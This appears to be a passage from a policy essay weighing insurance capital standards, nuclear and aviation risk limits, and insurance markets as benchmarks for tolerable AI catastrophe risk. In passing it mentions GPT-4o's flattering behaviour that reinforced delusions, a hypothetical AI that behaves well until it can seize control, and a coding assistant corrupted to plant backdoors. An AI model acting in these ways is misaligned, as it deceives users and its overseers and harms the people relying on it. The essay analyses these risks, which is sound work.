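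When an insurer fails, others can also repair some of the damage. Supervisors can transfer its policies to another company, and where guarantee schemes exist, they pay at least some of the remaining claims. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has modelled how much money such schemes would need. The EU could accept a 0.5% annual risk of insolvency partly because insolvency is survivable, and its decision did not permit anyone to take a 0.5% risk of killing people.

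A defender of the argument could point out that, other things being equal, if 0.5% is the most the EU will accept for a loss that can be partly compensated, the limit for one that can't should be lower still. But other things aren't equal. Officials chose 99.5% with an eye to credit ratings and to what insurers could afford. If the buffer had cost more, they might well have chosen a level below 99.5%, just as Bettis and colleagues suggested that the cost of cutting emissions might justify accepting more climate risk.

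Economists judge how much AI risk is tolerable by weighing the danger against the benefits instead of fixing a limit first. The Australian Treasury lecture describes a model by Charles Jones in which spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI can be worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's main version, the figure is above 8%. Using another model, Growiec and Prettner find that under some assumptions people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. Neither model needs the insurance rule, but both need a probability of catastrophe, so they rely on the same shaky estimates.

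The insurance argument supports only a demand for consistency. A society that requires its insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability should have to explain why it accepts worse odds for itself, though there may be a good reason.

### Limits from nuclear power and aviation

Regulators set limits on the probability of physical harm that are far stricter than 0.5%. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Solvency II's 0.5% is 50 times the first limit and 5,000 times the second. All the estimates in the table are above one in 10,000. Even Freitas Groff's lowest average, 0.03% by 2070, is about six in a million a year, which is above the nuclear threshold for broadly acceptable risk.

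The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is about three in a million a year. These limits are better precedents than the SCR because they concern deaths and apply to the danger itself. But they cover accidents that kill hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, far fewer than extinction would.

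The aviation figure appears in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting at the AI Action Summit between AI developers, officials, and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. (The views are the authors' own, not the OECD's.) Some participants doubted that such limits would transfer to AI. They said that the most advanced systems are new and keep changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that nobody can list everything a general-purpose system will be used for. Others replied that nuclear power was still new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

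The reply is right that a regulator can set a limit without a long accident record. But nuclear engineers could break an accident down into failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, and test those parts separately. AI developers don't yet have parts whose failure rates they can measure this way, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

For now, developers mostly use capability thresholds, which require them to take certain steps once a model reaches a certain ability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on how clearly they stated a risk tolerance. Almost all scored below 10%, and Meta scored highest, at 22%. xAI specified a level of harm for certain kinds of misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set no tolerance for losing control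 of its systems. No company combined severity with probability, which is the minimum needed for a comparison with 0.5% a year.

Many developers also judge a model by marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can climb without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk from the previous one, five releases use up the whole 0.5%. The best reason for wanting an explicit number is that a fixed limit on total risk, even a crude one, would not rise with each release.

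### Could a developer show that it complies?

Insurers can't confirm a 0.5% probability from experience either, but they have claims data and a prescribed formula. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer's own risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) on a series of claims. It rates severe, undetected misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Its overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

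Words like these can't be held against a numerical limit. Suppose "somewhat likely" means that safeguards would work 60% of the time. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.4%, and it passes. If it means 3%, the chance is 1.2%, and it fails. Both readings are reasonable English. (Anthropic also argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, which would lower both figures.)

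METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their main reason weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A method that might miss an increase in risk can't show that the risk is below 0.5% or any other figure.

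The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A later one, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used much more private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If reviewers with that much access can't be sure whether a model has reached a given capability, they can't certify a probability of catastrophe.

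Outsiders have even less evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide the full text because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

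Secrecy alone would not rule out a numerical standard. Insurers also keep their internal models confidential, but the supervisor sees them and can reject them. METR had no power to reject anything, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information before publication.

An insurer that breaches its SCR must also produce a recovery plan. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

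## Why existential AI losses fall outside insurance

AI losses vary widely in size. A chatbot that invents a refund policy might cost its owner a few hundred dollars, a claim any insurer could pay. An AI-enabled cyberattack on power grids might cost tens of billions, enough to strain the whole insurance market. An existential catastrophe would cost more than all the money in the world, and it would be uninsurable even if insurers had unlimited money.

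### Six conditions for insuring a risk

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out criteria that insurers still use to decide whether they can cover a new risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condensed them to six and applied them to AI. A risk is insurable if:

1. losses happen by chance;
2. the insurer can estimate how likely they are and how much they will cost;
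3. losses are mostly independent, so that premiums from the many policyholders without a loss pay the claims of the few who have one;
4. the largest possible loss has a limit;
5. some premium is acceptable to both insurer and customer; and
6. policyholders don't cause losses on purpose or grow careless because they have cover (moral hazard).

| Condition | AI hallucination | Failure of a widely shared AI model | Human extinction |
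|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | met | met | doubtful |
| Estimable | met | partly met | fails |
| Independent | met | fails | fails |
| Limited | met | fails | fails |
| Acceptable premium | met | fails | fails |
| No intent or moral hazard | met | met | doubtful |

Leung and colleagues rated hallucinations and shared-model failures. They did not rate extinction, so the last column extends their method.

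Hallucinations are false statements that an AI model presents as fact. One company's chatbot errors are mostly unrelated to another's, and a policy limit caps what the insurer pays. A refund policy invented by its chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The report also cites a more pessimistic assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, which found that generative AI as a whole fails three of Berliner's criteria outright. One is information asymmetry, because customers know far more than their insurer about how they use AI. Leung and colleagues' assessment can also be right, since they judged each kind of loss separately.

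Human extinction fails nearly every test of insurability. Every policyholder would suffer the loss at once, it would exceed all the wealth available to pay for it, and nobody can estimate its probability from experience. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that analysts can't even list the possible AI catastrophes, let alone assign them probabilities. A drug regulator, by contrast, may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but does know what liver damage looks like. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the odds and cost of each, which could help with survivable disasters.

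Insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction, even if the insurer knew the exact probability and had unlimited funds. Insurance pays people after they suffer a loss, and extinction would leave no claimant to receive the money, no insurer to send it and no court to enforce the contract. Such a policy would therefore be worth no premium to a buyer and would cost the insurer nothing to sell.

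An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. If AI systems permanently took control of the world, survivors might still hold valid insurance policies. But those policies would help only if a court had the power to enforce them and money could buy something that made up for the loss, and both seem unlikely.

### When thousands of customers depend on one model

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Large AI losses can therefore fail insurers' requirement that losses be independent, even when they are far too small to threaten humanity. An insurer can balance houses in Florida against houses in Norway because no hurricane hits both, but a flaw in a popular AI model could affect a Florida hospital and a Norwegian bank on the same day.

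Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. A mild version of such a mistake happened in 2025, when OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had become so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions.

Trout and colleagues point out some protections. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI applications keep a second provider as a backup. Developers also patch flaws quickly. But a backup doesn't help if the weakness lies in something all the models share, such as a protocol for connecting them to other software.

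### The cost of a $100 billion promise

Suppose an insurer promises to pay up to $100 billion after an AI catastrophe that has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $100 million a year. But the insurer can be sure of paying only if it has the full $100 billion available, and investors want a return for putting that money at risk. At 5% a year, the capital costs $5 billion, or 50 times the expected loss. (The 5% is an assumption, close to the EU's new 4.75% cost-of-capital rate.)

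The capital costs 50 times the expected loss, because the ratio is the cost of capital (0.05) divided by the probability of the catastrophe (0.001). The ratio rises as the catastrophe gets rarer, and at a probability of one in 10,000 it would be 500.

Independent risks are far cheaper to cover. If the insurer sold 10,000 separate policies of $10 million each, all with a 0.1% chance of a full loss, it would still have promised $100 billion in total and expect to pay $100 million a year. But in 99.5% of years it would face no more than 19 claims, or $190 million. It would need only $90 million of capital beyond the expected claims, which would cost $4.5 million a year instead of $5 billion.

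Because the chance of a payout is below 0.5%, a pure 99.5% value-at-risk rule would require no capital for this promise, and the insurer could comply fully without any money to pay a claim.

Global reinsurance capital reached $800 billion in 2026, according to Beinsure's *Record Global Reinsurance Capacity Turns Capital into Growth Ahead of 2027* (2026). The promise would tie up an eighth of that for one risk, and reinsurers already need the money to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and other risks. Investors might also want a return of more than 5%. Reinsurers' half-year return on equity was 19.9%, according to Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026). At a 10% cost of capital, backing the promise would cost $10 billion a year.

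Trout and colleagues expect a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain insurers without overwhelming them, and treat losses above about $50 billion as nearly uninsurable in the private market. The $50 billion figure is a rule of thumb. They don't derive it from Solvency II's 1-in-200 standard, which their glossary mentions to explain how regulators set capital.

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 suggest that the ceiling is about right, or even too high. They destroyed property worth about $42 billion in today's money, and insurers then withdrew so much terrorism cover that construction projects stopped and airlines grounded planes until the US government stepped in. COVID-19 caused direct health-related losses of over $10 trillion in the United States, more than 12 times the world's reinsurance capital.

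### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. A standard exclusion for generative AI, which any American insurer using the common policy forms can adopt, took effect on 1 January 2026. W.R. Berkley drafted a much broader one, covering claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use the exclusions they obtained; AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to do so.

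Other firms sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) followed in July, and Testudo began writing policies in January 2026. In June 2026, CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its product lines.

These specialist policies are small, with limits of $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats. Where insurers had taken a public position, about 53% of these pairings were covered, 20% were excluded and 27% were unclear. The figures are based on what insurers advertise, so actual policies may cover less. None of the products covered the combined losses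 of many insurers from a single model failure.

The reinsurer Gen Re explained in August 2026 why insurers handle the largest AI losses through policy wording instead of price. It used the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. An urn with one amber marble and 19 blue ones gives a 1-in-20 chance of drawing amber, so an insurer can price a bet on it. If nobody knows the marbles' colours, the insurer can't calculate the odds or set a fair price.

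Gen Re gives the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, that collects $150 million in premiums a year. About 200 customers a year have ordinary incidents costing $250,000 on average, so the insurer can price for $50 million in expected claims. In the example, 4,000 customers also use the same AI coding assistant, and someone corrupts it to plant hidden backdoors in their software. The insurer has no past data for estimating the odds of this, but it can calculate the most it could owe: 4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion, or 53 years of premiums. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses from shared software, the maximum falls to $400 million.

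This is a sensible way to keep an insurer solvent, and it requires no probability estimate. But it doesn't reduce the loss. If every affected customer lost $2 million, the customers would bear the other $7.6 billion themselves.

### Do insurers make AI safer?

Even if no policy can pay for extinction, insurers might help prevent it. Controls that stop an AI system from causing $5 billion of damage might also stop one that would have done much worse. Trout and colleagues accept that "no institution can insure extinction risks", but think covering related risks may help control them.

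Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, pricing and safety conditions more than offset companies' temptation to take more risk once they are covered. This is most likely where companies had little reason to be careful before they were insured. Trout argues that AI developers fit this description because they are racing for market share, their competitors benefit from their safety research, and a bankrupt company can't pay for all the damage it has done.

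In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff expect AI insurers, like cyber insurers, to protect customers from lawsuits without making their systems much safer. They point out that cyber insurers had poor data and relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. Insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so customers who improved their security saved little. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 caught insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Some of the lawyers they supplied after an attack discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case the findings came up in court.

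Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. Even crude premiums discourage some risk, because a company that deploys more AI pays more. Trout's preferred precedent is nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report said one per 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be within the right order of magnitude. (Trout now works for AIUC, which sells AI cover, but completed this research before joining.)

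Cyber insurance is the better comparison for the thousands of businesses that use AI, since no insurer can inspect them all closely. Nuclear insurance is a better comparison for the few companies that build the most advanced models, because a specialist insurer could inspect each company in depth. But even a close inspection may not establish what a model can do, as METR found at Anthropic.

Insurers also have no financial reason to prevent losses they will never pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion insured loss by 0.1 percentage points. It would save the insurer $10 million a year on average, half its cost, so the insurer has no financial reason to require it, even if it would also make extinction less likely. With a $1 billion policy limit, the average saving would be only $1 million a year.

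Smaller AI disasters may not resemble an existential one. An AI system that behaved well until it could seize control would generate no earlier claims for insurers to learn from. Insurance could therefore reduce existential risk only where the same failures also cause smaller losses that insurers cover.

### Bonds, mutuals and governments

Catastrophe bonds let insurers pass disaster losses to investors. Investors put money into a separate fund and earn a high return unless a specified disaster happens, in which case the fund pays for the damage. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers issue such bonds. Each developer would pay a rate that depended partly on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less.

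Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the fund each year. Investors in poorly understood risks want to be paid several times that in addition, so the annual payment is 10–14% of the fund. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of $350–500 million. Reti and Weil think it could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

That is still far below $50 billion. The market could probably find more money, since non-life reinsurance capital from outside investors reached $147 billion in mid-2026 (Gallin, *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1'26 to record $147bn*, 2026). The price is the bigger obstacle. At 10–14%, a $100 billion fund would cost $10–14 billion a year. Leung and colleagues add that nobody has agreed on a measurable event to trigger payment. An outage at an AI provider, for example, may not match what its customers lose.

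Reti and Weil say the bonds would also reduce the risk of extinction, because developers would improve their safety to get a lower rate. That could happen if the index measured the right things. But the bond price would not reflect the risk of extinction, because investors have no reason to demand extra interest for an outcome that would make every other investment worthless too. Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody will buy the bonds, that would be a warning of high AI risk, but it could only be a warning of disasters after which investors still care about money.

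Trout recommends that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to insure each other against catastrophes, as American nuclear operators do. The mutual could inspect its members and pay for safety research that no single company would fund. If developers refused to form one, the government could require them to buy cover and make insurers provide it jointly. A mutual could monitor developers more closely than bond investors can, so it has a better chance of preventing the failures that lead to existential catastrophe, but it could not pay for such a catastrophe. Even a survivable disaster might bankrupt several members just when the mutual needed their money.

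Governments can cover larger losses because they can borrow or raise taxes after a disaster instead of setting money aside beforehand. This avoids most of the $5 billion annual capital cost in the earlier example. In the American scheme for nuclear accidents, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry the next $13 billion, and the government the rest. With the same layers, the government would pay about $86.5 billion of a $100 billion AI disaster. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI. But a government can pay only if it survives the disaster and still has an economy to tax.

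### Paying before the catastrophe

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has suggested "apocalypse insurance". A company that endangers everyone's lives would have to pay people now, in proportion to the risk, because no claimants would be left to compensate after the catastrophe.

This applies even to existential losses, because people don't have to survive the loss to be paid. But it is not really insurance, since it promises no payment after a loss. It works more like a tax on dangerous activity, with the revenue shared among the people in danger.

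The amount developers would owe for extinction risk depends almost entirely on its probability. Suppose the world is worth $2,000 trillion, very roughly 20 years of its economic output. At a 0.5% annual risk of extinction, developers would owe $10 trillion a year, or $1,250 for each of 8 billion people. At six in a million, the lowest average among the estimates discussed earlier, they would owe $12 billion, or $1.50 per person. The largest companies could afford the smaller bill, but the larger one would end AI development, and nobody can show which probability is closer to the truth.

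Developers might also offer to pay with a share of future profits, which would cost them nothing today and so do little to discourage risk. Some people would not accept any sum for a risk to their children's lives, so the scheme would amount to a ban if it required everyone's consent.
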